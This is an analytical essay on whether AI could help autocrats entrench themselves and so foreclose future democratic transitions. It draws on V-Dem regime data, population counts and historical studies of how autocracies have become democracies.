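# AI and the Loss of Future Transitions from Autocracy to Democracy

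## The argument and the terms it uses

An autocracy is a country whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair multiparty elections. Autocracies often end. In *Democracy's Third Wave*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1991) counted at least 30 countries that became democracies between 1974 and 1990, which roughly doubled the number of democratic governments in the world. Artificial intelligence (AI) may now help autocrats watch, censor and police their people, and eventually govern with the help of far fewer people. If it does, some countries that would otherwise have become democracies will remain autocracies.

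The argument that this cost is the largest one has five steps:

1. Most people live under autocracy.
2. Without AI, some of these autocracies would have become democracies.
3. AI lowers the chance that they do.
4. Democracy is worth a great deal to the people who gain it.
5. So the missing transitions are the largest cost of AI that keeps autocrats in power.

Steps 1 to 4 support the conclusion that lost transitions are a real harm, but not that they are the largest one. That claim requires comparing them with other harms, such as harsher repression of people who would have lived under the same regime anyway.

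### Regime types and transitions

The usual terms come from *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018), which classifies countries into four types. The classification uses data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks several thousand country experts to score political institutions. V-Dem applies the classification in its yearly report, and the examples below follow *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

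| Regime type | What defines it | Example, end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty election for the chief executive or for the legislature | China |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections for both, but not free and fair ones | Russia |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with broad suffrage and freedom of expression and association | Brazil |
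| Liberal democracy | An electoral democracy where courts and legislature also check the executive and the law protects individual liberties | Denmark |

Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data* explains that an autocracy is closed if it has no elections for the chief executive, the legislature, or both. A monarchy with contested parliamentary elections is therefore a closed autocracy if no election affects who is chief executive.

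A democratic transition is a country's change from autocracy to democracy, which in this scheme means crossing the line between electoral autocracy and electoral democracy. Lührmann and colleagues count a country as a democracy if it meets three conditions. The experts' scores, on scales from 0 to 4, must put its elections above 2 both for being multiparty in practice and for being free and fair. The country must also score above 0.5 on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines 41 indicators.

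Any cut-off of this kind counts some very small changes as transitions. Zambia scored 0.49 on the index from 1994 to 2004 and counted as an electoral autocracy. From 2005 to 2007 it counted as an electoral democracy, although Our World in Data points out that its score had hardly moved. Portugal in 1974 is a better example than Zambia in 2005 of what is lost when a transition doesn't happen.

Nord and colleagues call it liberalization when an autocracy becomes more democratic, whether or not it becomes a democracy. Myanmar, for example, liberalized in the 2010s but remained an autocracy, and it lost the reforms after the military coup of 2021. The opposite, autocratization, is a substantial decline in democracy, and it can start in a democracy or an autocracy.

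Transitions to democracy have tended to come close together. A wave of democratization, Huntington's idea, is a period in which transitions to democracy clearly outnumber transitions away from it. Doorenspleet (2000), in *Reassessing the Three Waves of Democratization*, noted that scholars had come to take the idea for granted, and then re-examined it. Huntington's third wave began with Portugal's Carnation Revolution in 1974, and *Is the Third Wave Obsolete?*, in Journal of Democracy, treats it as long over. Waves matter to the argument because, if chances to leave autocracy come in clusters, a regime that survives one cluster with the help of AI may not face another for decades.

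### Entrenchment, foreclosure and a harm without a date

Entrenchment means that an existing ruler or regime becomes harder to remove. Entrenching an autocrat keeps an existing autocracy in place, whereas a seizure of power in a democracy takes free elections away from people who had them.

Foreclosure is the loss of democratic transitions that would otherwise have happened. Entrenchment can cause it but doesn't have to, because an autocrat who falls may give way to another autocrat or to a war. Libya held elections in 2012, after the overthrow of Muammar Gaddafi, and was an electoral democracy for about a year, but by 2014 it was in civil war and a closed autocracy again. If Gaddafi had stayed in power, the foreclosed transition would have been very short-lived. The exit rate, the yearly probability that a regime of one type changes into the other type (here, that an autocracy becomes a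 democracy), is therefore a more useful measure than the rate at which autocrats lose office.

Foreclosure is a counterfactual harm, meaning the difference between what happens and what would have happened without AI. When soldiers took over Niger in 2023, and when the Emir of Kuwait suspended the National Assembly in 2024, there was an event to report, and the country's democracy score later fell. When a transition fails to occur, nothing visible happens, because the same people govern and the country keeps its label in the dataset. Nobody can name the victims, since nobody knows which country would have changed. Epidemiologists face a similar problem with air pollution. They can estimate how many deaths it causes by comparing death rates, but they can't identify which deaths those were.

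Comparing rates over time can also mislead. Nord and colleagues find that 73 countries were becoming more democratic in 1992 and only 18 in 2012, and that the number has stayed around 18 to 20 since then. The fall was over by 2012, before most of the AI tools in question existed, so something else caused it and may still be keeping the number low. Evidence for foreclosure has to separate the effect of AI from the effect of that earlier cause.

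### Blocked, delayed or merely rarer

"AI prevents transitions" can mean several things, and they differ enormously in cost.

A permanent block means that the autocracy never becomes a democracy. A delay means that the transition happens later than it otherwise would have. If it happens in 2060 instead of 2040, the people who live there in between lose twenty years of democracy. A lower chance means that a transition remains possible every year but is less likely in any given year.

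Some arithmetic helps with the last case. Suppose the exit rate is 2 percent a year, a round number chosen only for illustration. Out of 100 autocracies, about 64 would then become democracies at some point within 50 years, because the share that never leaves is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.36. Halve the exit rate to 1 percent and the 64 become about 40. The average wait for a transition is one divided by the rate, so it goes from 50 years to 100. A lower chance thus looks like a delay when one averages over many countries. For any single country it is more of a lottery: some leave when they would have left anyway, and others miss their opening and stay autocratic for another lifetime. (The sum treats each year as independent of the others, which the existence of waves makes doubtful. It is good enough to show the size of the effect.)

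A permanent block requires much more than the milder cases do, so estimates of its probability do not apply to them. An article by 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on using their careers to address large global problems, roughly estimates the risk of "stable totalitarianism" at below 1 percent over about the next century. The term means a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or forever. According to the article, such a regime could ruin the whole human future only if it arose, dominated a large part of the world, and then removed every source of change, including the death of its founder. A president could stay in office for twenty more years without meeting any of these conditions.

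The milder cases can grow into the severe one, though. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes leaders who are secure for ten years and use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to prepare the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", where lock-in is an event that leaves far fewer long-run outcomes likely. His example is a world government, but he adds that individual countries could use AI to entrench their own regimes in the same way. The result would last indefinitely if the country became the dominant power or could keep a stable share of power. Delay becomes permanent only if each period of security leads to a longer one, and no regime has yet managed that for long. If every autocracy did, the world would end up with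 either a frozen map, in which no country changes type, or a one-way closure, in which countries change only from democracy to autocracy.

### Who holds which premise, and on what evidence

No standard text puts the five steps together. Different authors hold different parts of the argument, mostly on the way to some other conclusion.

Political scientists who count regimes claim that most people live under autocracy, and this is the least disputed of the five claims. Nord and colleagues put the share at 74 percent of the world's population. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's problem profile for 80,000 Hours, starts from nearly the same number, almost six billion people without free and fair elections. The evidence is expert coding of regimes, and the disputes are about where to draw the line between autocracy and democracy and on which side a few very large countries fall.

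The evidence that some of these autocracies would have become democracies is the historical record. Nord and colleagues report 149 episodes of democratization in 110 nondemocratic countries between 1970 and 2024, though an episode is a substantial improvement and does not always end in a transition. The weak point is projecting this record into the future. Huntington, writing during the third wave, named five factors behind it and asked whether they would last, strengthen or fade. He also warned that social science "cannot provide reliable answers" about whether the wave would stop or reverse. Premise 2 requires a weaker prediction, since it holds even if only a few of today's autocracies would have become democracies. But the size of the loss depends on how many would have, and Huntington's warning fully applies to any estimate of that number.

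Most of the writing on AI concerns premise 3, that AI lowers the chance of a transition. Theory, statistics and recent cases all bear on it. On the theoretical side, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) observes that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace them all. The paper is about seizing power, in democracies as well as autocracies, but a ruler already in power would gain the same independence. 80,000 Hours concludes that ordinary people would then have no labor worth withholding and almost no means of using force, so strikes and uprisings would lose much of their power. These arguments concern AI that can do most human work, so they do not settle what effect the cameras and censorship software of the last ten years have had.

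In a statistical study, *Why does AI hinder democratization?*, Chu, Chang and Lin (2025) report that advances in AI and in information and communication technology have hindered democracy in many countries over the past decade. Their explanation, given in an abstract that Bownds (2025) reproduces on his blog, is that both rulers and civil society can use the technology, but rulers are more likely to have the large administrative datasets that make it powerful. The study treats AI and communication technology together, so it is hard to say how much of the effect is due to AI.

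The Peace Research Institute Oslo commentary *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* notes that recorded incidents of public dissent in China have kept rising even as digital control has deepened. That counts against the idea that surveillance makes protest impossible. It is weaker evidence about transitions to democracy, because a regime can survive many local protests, and the commentary acknowledges that surveillance may be suppressing dissent that would otherwise occur. Nepali Times' *Can democracy survive AI?* is more pessimistic. It predicts that AI will at first make both tightly closed and very open societies more fragile, and later, once a few actors control the most advanced models, will "harden autocracies and fray democracies".

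Whether democracy is valuable to those who gain it is partly an empirical question, which can be studied by comparing countries before and after they democratize, and partly a moral one. In its profile, 80,000 Hours gives both kinds of reason for valuing democracy. Unchecked power has led to atrocities, such as the Khmer Rouge's murder of a quarter of Cambodia's population, and on some philosophical views having a say in one's own government is good in itself. 80,000 Hours admits that its specific arguments feel "more brittle" than the plain intuition that a handful of people should not control everyone's future. The profile also concerns a far more extreme concentration of power than exists in a typical autocracy today. Premise 4 has to hold for ordinary autocracies, and most autocracies are nothing like Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge.

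Nobody cited here argues for the conclusion as it stands. 80,000 Hours comes closest, writing that stable totalitarianism would "end any hope of the situation improving in the future". It thus names foreclosure as a harm in its own right, but only for a regime that survives for centuries or more. MacAskill leans the other way, because he thinks which values persist matters much more for the long run than whether a particular regime does.

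To rank missing transitions above the other harms, one would have to multiply together the number of people affected, the drop in the exit rate, the years of democracy each transition would have brought, and the value of a year of democracy. The years are easy to overestimate. Indonesia began to democratize in 1998, after the fall of President Suharto, and was an electoral democracy for more than two decades, but Nord and colleagues have classed it as an electoral autocracy since 2024. If AI had kept Suharto's regime in place, Indonesians would have lost those two decades of democracy, a large loss but much smaller than losing democracy permanently.

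## How many people live under autocracy

V-Dem's count of people living under autocracy rose by more than 270 million when it classified Indonesia as an electoral autocracy. The claim that most people live under autocracy depends on many such classifications, and those of a few populous countries affect it far more than the rest.

### From experts' answers to regime types

V-Dem asks its experts narrow questions with defined answers, rather than whether a country is a democracy. One question is whether a national election was free and fair, considering the campaign, election day and the aftermath. An answer of 0 means that the official result had little or nothing to do with the will of the people, and 4 means that any errors were largely unintentional and had no significant consequences. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) reports that five to ten experts usually answer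 each question about a country in a given year, and that they often disagree, typically by almost one point on a five-point scale like this one.

Experts disagree partly because they use the scale differently, so one expert's 3 can be another's 2. V-Dem's statistical model therefore estimates where each expert draws the line between one score and the next. It also estimates how reliable each expert is, and gives less weight to someone who raises a score where most colleagues lower it. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues explain in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that the model produces a range as well as a best estimate. The range widens when experts disagree, and V-Dem carries it through every later calculation.

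The Electoral Democracy Index has five components, each scored from 0 to 1. Two are largely factual: the share of citizens with the right to vote, and whether voters elect the officials who govern. The other three (freedom of association, freedom of expression and clean elections) each combine six to nine of the experts' ratings. V-Dem sets the index at the midpoint between the average and the product of the five components. Because of the product, one very low score lowers the index sharply. With equal weights, a country that scores 0.9 on four components and 0.1 on clean elections has an average of 0.74 but a product of only 0.07, so its index is about 0.40, too low for a democracy.

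The last step sorts countries into the four regime types using the cut-offs given earlier, including the score of 0.5 on this index. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators (Michael Coppedge, John Gerring, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Jan Teorell) call the cut-offs arbitrary in a commentary printed with the report by Nord and colleagues. For instance, Nigeria and Zambia both scored 0.50 in 2025 after rounding, but Nigeria counts as a democracy and Zambia as an autocracy.

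### The count at the end of 2025

Nord and colleagues published these figures in March 2026:

| Regime type | Countries | Share of world population | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed autocracy | 35 | 28% | 2.3 billion |
| Electoral autocracy | 57 | 46% | 3.8 billion |
| Electoral democracy | 56 | 19% | 1.6 billion |
| Liberal democracy | 31 | 7% | 0.6 billion |

About 6 billion people, 74 percent of the world's population, live in the 92 autocracies, and the other 26 percent live in the 87 democracies. In 2005, 50 percent lived under each type of government.

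Autocracies narrowly outnumber democracies in V-Dem's count, by 92 to 87. Five of the 92 are territories that V-Dem codes separately from sovereign states: Hong Kong, Gaza, the West Bank, Somaliland and Zanzibar. Without them, the two totals would be equal.

The margins of error are wider than that gap. Thirteen of the democracies score so close to the line that they could be autocracies, and eight of the autocracies could be democracies. The true number of democracies could therefore be anywhere from 74 to 95, and the number of autocracies from 84 to 105. The totals would reach either end of these ranges only if every doubtful case on one side of the line were misclassified. That is unlikely if the errors are independent of each other, but more likely if the experts share a bias.

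### How much depends on a few large countries

The range of 74 to 95 refers to countries, so it gives little idea of the uncertainty about how many people live under autocracy. The Maldives and Nigeria are both doubtful democracies, but only Nigeria, with more than 200 million people, could noticeably change the share of the world's population living under autocracy. Counting it as an autocracy would raise that share from 74 percent to about 77 percent.

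More than half of the 6 billion people in autocracies live in just four countries: China, India, Indonesia and Pakistan. India matters most for the uncertainty, because hardly anyone disputes that China is an autocracy. (Nord and colleagues write at one point that India has been an "electoral democracy" since 2017. This is a slip, since their country table and their population figures both treat it as an electoral autocracy.)

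India has almost 1.5 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people, or about 18 percent. Counting it as a democracy would lower the share of people in autocracies from 74 to about 56 percent. Each row of the table below counts one more country as a democracy. The scores are from the Electoral Democracy Index, with standard deviations in brackets to show their uncertainty.

| Also counted as a democracy | Population | Score in 2025 | Share of people then in autocracies |
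| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | almost 1.5 billion | 0.38 (0.046) | about 56% |
| Indonesia | 274 million | 0.46 (0.059) | about 53% |
| Mexico | 127 million | 0.47 (0.055) | about 51% |
| Pakistan | 251 million | 0.30 (0.033) | about 48% |

Indonesia and Mexico are both among V-Dem's eight doubtful autocracies. Reclassifying them as democracies is well within the margin of error, but reclassifying them and not India would lower the share of people living under autocracy only to about 69 percent. India is the only country whose reclassification would greatly change the total, and its score is more than two and a half standard deviations below 0.5, which is outside V-Dem's margin of error. Counting India as a democracy therefore requires distrusting V-Dem's ratings or defining democracy differently.

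Even then, a narrow majority of people would live under autocracy. The share would drop below half only if Pakistan, or several smaller countries with similarly low scores, also joined the democracies.

### Back to 1978 or back to 1995

The weight of large countries also explains why Nord and colleagues report that democracy is back at its 1978 level for the average person, but only at its 1995 level for the average country. Both figures come from V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which adds civil liberties and checks on the executive to the electoral index. The simple average across countries peaked at 0.41 in 2012 and has since fallen by 10 percent. The average weighted by population peaked at 0.39 in 2003 and has since fallen by 30 percent.

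India accounts for much of the difference. Its score has fallen by 0.31 since 2008. In the simple average, India is one country out of 179, so this fall lowers the world's score by less than 0.002, about 4 percent of the total decline. In the weighted average, India counts for about 18 percent, so the same fall lowers the world's score by about 0.055, nearly half of the total decline. The weighted estimate is rough because countries' shares of the population changed over the period. Several of the countries that improved are small, such as Fiji, the Seychelles and Timor-Leste, so their gains offset losses elsewhere in the simple average but barely affect the weighted one.

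Nord and colleagues prefer the population-weighted figure because democracy is rule by the people, and they think gains in small countries do not make up for losses in large ones. The four principal investigators prefer to count every country once. They warn that India or the United States may drive much of a weighted trend, and note that 175 of the 179 countries showed no statistically significant change on the liberal index between 2024 and 2025.

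The argument about lost transitions requires counting both people and countries. The harm falls on people, so an estimate of its size has to count each person equally. But regimes change one country at a time, so the exit rate applies to the 92 autocracies, not to the 6 billion people living in them. A single event in Beijing or Delhi could affect more people than dozens of transitions elsewhere.

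There are 87 democracies now, up from 36 fifty years ago, so "back to 1978" does not mean that every transition of the third wave has been reversed.

### Whether the experts have become harsher

Little and Meng doubt that experts' standards stay the same over time. News coverage of democratic decline has increased, and experts who follow it may judge the same behavior more severely than they would have twenty years ago. V-Dem's model can correct for one unusually harsh expert, but it assumes that each expert's standards are constant. If all experts became harsher, the data would appear to show a real decline in democracy.

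To avoid this problem, Little and Meng gathered indicators that require little judgment. Governing parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, though they should lose less often if rulers were getting better at undermining elections. The winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their last permitted term 234 times. They made a serious attempt to stay on in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend over the period. One indicator, the number of journalists jailed by governments, has worsened since about 2000, although the number murdered has fallen since about 2008. An index that averages a dozen of the indicators, excluding the figures on journalists, was near its all-time high in 2020.

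Knutsen and colleagues, who include V-Dem's founding director, reply that pessimism could produce a false global trend only if it affected most of the experts and their answers to many separate questions. They concede that the model would probably miss a bias that all of a country's experts shared in the same years. Since 2020, V-Dem has therefore asked new experts who rate recent years to also rate selected earlier dates, as far back as 1900, so that they judge the present against a longer history. Knutsen and colleagues also tested the ratings for growing pessimism and found no evidence of it.

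Knutsen and colleagues also criticize the alternative index. Among countries that score at least 0.4 on V-Dem's electoral index, the two measures hardly agree (the correlation is 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement). They argue that elected leaders who dismantle democracy today mostly weaken courts, the press and civil society while continuing to hold elections. An index based largely on election rules and results can miss much of this. *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, a reply from Freedom House, an American organization that also rates countries, likewise attributes the disagreement to Freedom House's wider range of indicators, which include civil liberties.

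Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues sought a middle way in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) by using observable facts to predict the scores of three well-known indices. The predicted scores fell later and by less than some of the original indices, and showed that the average level of democracy had either stagnated or declined modestly. This is probably the fairest reading of the evidence up to about 2020. Gerring is also one of V-Dem's principal investigators and a coauthor of its reply, so the two camps are closer than the exchange suggests. In their closing response, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng write that everyone involved agrees that democracy is eroding or breaking down in at least some countries.

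The dispute is mostly about the trend, while the claim that most people live under autocracy is about the present level. Harsher scoring by experts might have pushed Mexico, at 0.47, into the autocracy category, but it cannot explain scores as low as China's 0.07, Vietnam's 0.15 or Russia's 0.17. For India to be misclassified, the experts' shared bias would have to have lowered its score by at least 0.12 points. That would be a large bias, but India is also the country where an error would matter most.

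The Indian government has objected to its ratings on similar grounds. In a 2022 paper, Sanjeev Sanyal and Aakanksha Arora of the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council complained that indices like V-Dem's depend on the opinions of a few unnamed experts and on highly subjective questions. They are right that few experts answer any one question. But Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022, updated in 2026) points out that other datasets also find a decline in India. These include Freedom House, the Economist Intelligence Unit and the Lexical Index, which sorts countries by the kind of elections they hold.

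Democracy indices do not all agree that the decline has ended Indian democracy. The Lexical Index still classifies India as a democracy, so the number of people living in democracies has fallen less in its data than in V-Dem's. The Indian objection is therefore a weak argument that democracy has not declined there, but a stronger reason not to rely on the figure of 74 percent alone. A better estimate of the share of people living under autocracy is a range from a little over half to three quarters.

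### How many people a freeze would catch

If every country's regime were frozen as it stood at the end of 2025, 6 billion people would live in autocracies. A freeze at the end of 2005 would have left about 3.3 billion people in autocracies, half of the world population at the time. Some of the difference comes from population growth, and most of the rest comes from India, which is counted as an autocracy in 2025 but not in 2005.

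The number of people living in democracies has changed just as quickly. Our World in Data reports that it fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, while the number of democracies fell only from 95 to 87.

Even one year can change the count. Democracy Without Borders' *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels* lists Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Zambia as becoming autocracies in 2025, and Guyana, Mongolia and Nigeria as becoming democracies. If regimes had been frozen at the end of 2024, more than 200 million Nigerians would count as living under autocracy. If they had been frozen a year later, the same people would count as living under democracy. That difference is mostly an effect of the cut-off between the two categories. The date matters more for India, because its score fell a long way both before and after it crossed the cut-off.

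If current trends continue, a later freeze would leave more people under autocracy. About 41 percent of the world's population lives in countries that are becoming less democratic, and 5 percent lives in the 18 countries that are becoming more democratic. Thirteen of the countries in decline are still democracies, and three of those, the United States, the United Kingdom and Italy, have about 470 million inhabitants in total. Under a one-way closure, in which democracies could still become autocracies but autocracies could no longer become democracies, the number of people under autocracy could therefore keep growing. These trends could reverse. The figures run only to the end of 2025, before Hungary's election of April 2026, but Hungary has fewer than 10 million people and could change the global share by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

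This count doesn't measure how many of these people would otherwise have gained democracy. The loss would equal 6 billion people only if every autocracy were going to become a democracy. Indonesia and Mexico might return to democracy after one or two good elections, while Saudi Arabia and North Korea might have remained autocracies for generations even without AI. An estimate of the loss would have to multiply each country's population by its chance of a transition. That chance matters most for China, which has almost a quarter of all the people who live under autocracy. It is also hardest to judge there, because China has no past transition to democracy from which to estimate the chance of another.

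## How autocracies have become democracies

The rate at which countries leave autocracy varies from period to period. At least 30 countries became democracies between 1974 and 1990, but the number of democracies in the world fell from 29 to 12 between 1926 and 1942. The way countries leave autocracy is clearer, and in most cases the ruler was trying to prevent the transition.

### Three waves and two reversals

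The usual dates for the waves come from Huntington's *Democracy's Third Wave*, which starts the first wave in the 1820s, when the United States gave the vote to a large proportion of its men. The last figure in the table is also Huntington's, as reported in Rowen's *The Tide Underneath the 'Third Wave'* (1995).

| Period | Direction | Democracies at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1820s to 1926 | First wave | 29 |
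| 1922 to 1942 | First reversal | 12 |
| 1940s to 1962 | Second wave | 36 |
| 1960 to 1975 | Second reversal | 30 |
| 1974 to 1990, when Huntington was writing | Third wave | 59 |

During the reversals, people already in power or close to it ended most of the democracies that fell. Either the army removed an elected government, or an elected leader took full control, usually by declaring an emergency. Each reversal also produced a new kind of autocracy: fascism in the 1920s and 1930s, and the long-term military governments of Brazil and Argentina in the 1960s and 1970s. Huntington thought a third reversal might do the same. He listed as one possibility an "electronic dictatorship" that would keep power by manipulating information and the media, though he did not think it very likely.

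The pattern is less regular than it looks in a table. The second reversal was a net loss of only six democracies in about fifteen years. Doorenspleet found little sign of a reversal at all, and objected that the democratic share of the world's countries is a poor measure for that period because decolonization created many new autocracies without ending any democracy. Waves in opposite directions can also overlap. Many countries were still democratizing after 2000, but Nord and colleagues already see a growing wave of autocratization in those years, with 105 episodes in 75 countries over the past 25 years. Marc Plattner, founding coeditor of the Journal of Democracy, asks in that journal whether there is any current wave.

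Three waves of democratization in two centuries are too few to show that another is due. The third was already slowing in the 1990s. Diamond (1997) wrote that the number of electoral democracies had tripled since 1974, but this growth had slowed every year since 1991 and was by then close to zero.

### Why transitions come close together

A change in one great power's policy can affect many autocracies at once. The Allied victory in the Second World War started the second wave. In the 1970s and 1980s, the European Community helped to secure democracy in Greece, Spain and Portugal, because people there saw democracy as necessary for the economic benefits of membership. From the mid-1970s, the United States also became a major promoter of democracy, which it had not always been.

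Eastern Europe is the clearest case of an outside power ending its support for autocracies. Soviet control had been the main obstacle to democracy there, and once it ended, transitions followed within months of each other. Huntington saw no comparable external obstacle in Africa, Asia or the Middle East. He also pointed out that no communist regime created by a domestic revolution had yet fully democratized. He named China, Vietnam, Laos and Cuba among the regimes that seemed determined to stay in power, and all four are still closed autocracies.

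Imitation is another reason for clustering. Huntington calls it "snowballing" and thinks that the events in Eastern Europe influenced other autocrats more than the people they ruled. Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of Zaire, was horrified by television pictures of the execution of his friend Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator. A few months later he announced that two other parties could compete in elections. In April 1990 the king of Nepal lifted a ban on political parties, and his government cited "the international situation" as one reason. Nepal is a democracy today, but Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, is an autocracy. This fits Huntington's warning that imitation achieves little where internal conditions are unfavorable.

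Clustering makes an average exit rate a poor guide to any particular decade.

### What researchers have counted

A list of transitions to democracy leaves out every autocracy that gave way to another autocracy. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) includes them in a dataset of 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group supplies the leaders and controls policy. Iran has never been a democracy since independence, but it counts as two regimes because clerics replaced the shah and his advisers in 1979. The assassination of President Anwar Sadat of Egypt did not end the regime, because his successor, Hosni Mubarak, came from the same inner circle.

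About 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended were replaced by another autocracy. So fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. After the Cold War, regimes that collapsed were more likely to become democracies. Of those that collapsed from 1990 to 2010, democracy replaced about two in three dominant-party regimes and about half of personalist ones, in which a single ruler controls policy and appointments.

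How an autocracy ends is closely related to whether democracy follows. Democracy followed in fewer than one in five cases when the regime was ended by force, through a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion, but in nearly three quarters of cases when it ended through an election or rule changes made by insiders. Geddes and colleagues do not conclude that force itself prevents democracy, because regimes that fall to force may differ in other ways from those that don't.

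The political scientist Michael Miller's *Shock to the System* (2021) traces more than nine in ten transitions since 1800 to one of two paths. In the more common one, the transition closely followed a violent shock. In the other, an established ruling party allowed democracy and later won power again in free elections. Miller gives the numbers in an interview, Democracy Paradox's *Michael Miller on the Unexpected Paths to Democratization* (2021). Of 139 transitions, about 100 took the first path and 37 took the second, including ten that fit both.

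According to a review from PRIO, Miller's definition of a shock includes coups, civil wars, assassinations, defeat in war and the withdrawal of a dominant foreign power. The people who cause these shocks are usually fighting for power and seldom seek democracy. Democracy tends to come a few years later, when an insecure new leader faces public pressure and has little to lose by giving in. Too much disorder prevents this, because a collapsed state cannot implement democracy.

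The delay explains much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. Suppose that officers overthrow a dictator and install a general, who loses an election four years later and leaves. Geddes and colleagues would count a forced breakdown that led to autocracy, and then a peaceful one that led to democracy. Miller would count one transition that followed a shock. Geddes and colleagues also start with breakdowns and find that most violent ones do not lead to democracy, while Miller starts with transitions to democracy and finds that most came after violence. An autocrat who becomes better at preventing coups may therefore also prevent a later transition to democracy, even if nobody was planning one.

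### Transitions that rulers did not want

Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, asked whether rulers had meant to democratize. He started with 316 episodes between 1800 and 2015 that met at least one of eight definitions of democratization. The definitions require a large rise in a country's democracy score, the crossing of a threshold, or, in a few cases, both. He dropped 46 episodes in which he found no identifiable democratic reform, leaving 270. He wrote a summary of each from histories, newspapers, memoirs and diplomatic cables, more than 2,000 sources in all. He then rated, on a five-point scale, how confident he was that a mistake by the ruler or the ruling group had contributed to democratization.

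Treisman defines a mistake as a choice with a worse expected result than another choice the ruler could have made. The expected result depends on the real probabilities, whatever the ruler believed at the time. Mistakes therefore include logical decisions based on false information, but not sensible gambles that happen to fail.

Mistakes "probably" or "very probably" contributed in 74 percent of cases on average, and in 67 to 85 percent depending on the definition of democratization. In 23 percent, the ruler appears to have chosen democracy deliberately. In the other 3 percent, the ruler fell before any reform but had made no clear mistake. *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman's account for general readers in Asterisk, gives the example of Ecuador in the 1930s, where mass protests during the Great Depression forced out a president who had come to power by fraud and had no obvious way to save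 himself.

Treisman also checked five well-known theories of why rulers might give up power on purpose. At least one fit 29 percent of cases. The theory that deadlocked groups agree to a compromise fit the most, at 16 percent. The theory that elites grant democracy to convince the poor of future redistribution, and so prevent a revolution, fit only 5 percent.

These judgments are open to hindsight bias, since any ruler who fell can look careless afterwards. Treisman had an assistant code 14 randomly chosen cases without seeing his results, and each found mistakes in 12. But the assistant used the same sources, so the check does little to test for bias in them. Two thirds of the rulers who made a mistake made at least two, so in many cases a reader could reject one mistake without changing the classification.

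A more serious limit is that Treisman studied only autocracies that democratized. Rulers who stayed in power must have made mistakes too, and without knowing how many, nobody can calculate how much a mistake raises the chance of a transition. Treisman accepts this and makes no general causal claim. His evidence is much stronger for the narrower claim that most rulers who lost power to democracy had been trying to keep it. If mistakes matter as much as he thinks, anything that helps rulers avoid them, including AI, would lower the exit rate.

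### The routes out

The studies describe five main routes, and many transitions combine several. The percentages in the table are Treisman's averages for how often each kind of mistake contributed to a transition. They add up to more than 74 because many rulers made several mistakes.

| Route | Example | Rulers' mistakes that opened it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass protest | Bangladesh, 1990 | Violence that backfired (22%), refusing concessions (13%), too little repression (12%), concessions that strengthened the opposition (10%) |
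| Elite or military defection | Guatemala, 1944 | Alienating the army or security services (26%), alienating civilian allies (15%) |
| An election the ruler misjudges | Chile, 1988 | Mishandling an election or referendum (22%) |
| Succession | Spain, after 1975 | Giving power to a secret reformer or a weak defender of the regime (8%) |
| Defeat or outside pressure | Argentina, after the Falklands War | A major foreign policy failure (17%) |

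Most transitions involve protest. Historians mention popular mobilization in 75 to 84 percent of Treisman's cases, depending on the definition. In Bangladesh, security forces shot several students and a professor, and the nationwide demonstrations that followed led to the arrest of President Ershad. But protest often fails. In Belarus in 2020, hundreds of thousands protested against a fraudulent election, but Alexander Lukashenko stayed in power. Miller argues that protest works best against a ruler who already has little to lose from democracy. According to PRIO's review, this would explain why no transition followed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

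In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), the political scientist Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. Success meant achieving the campaign's own goal, such as removing a dictator, and democracy did not always follow. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) reported that the success rate of nonviolent revolutions had fallen from as high as 65 percent in the 1990s to below 34 percent since 2010, and that violent ones had done even worse. Chenoweth attributed the nonviolent decline partly to governments that had learned to respond better and partly to the movements, which had become smaller and relied more on street demonstrations and digital organizing.

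Losing the loyalty of the army or security services is the most common mistake on Treisman's list. In Guatemala in 1944, official congressional election results gave the government's candidates about 4,000 more votes than were cast, and disgusted officers overthrew the dictator. Losing civilian allies can be as dangerous. Juan Perón came to power in Argentina with the support of the Catholic Church, but in 1955 he started a dispute with the bishops that briefly united his enemies. In Kenya in 2002, President Daniel arap Moi chose the untested Uhuru Kenyatta as his party's candidate over more senior colleagues, who defected and helped the opposition win.

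Autocrats hold elections to show their strength, and some are weaker than they think. Augusto Pinochet was certain that he would win the Chilean referendum. His team had seen the Philippine dictator Ferdinand Marcos disgraced by a fraudulent election in 1986, and decided that their best defense was to make fraud impossible. After losing, Pinochet demanded a state of emergency, according to other members of the junta. The vote ended his rule only because they refused.

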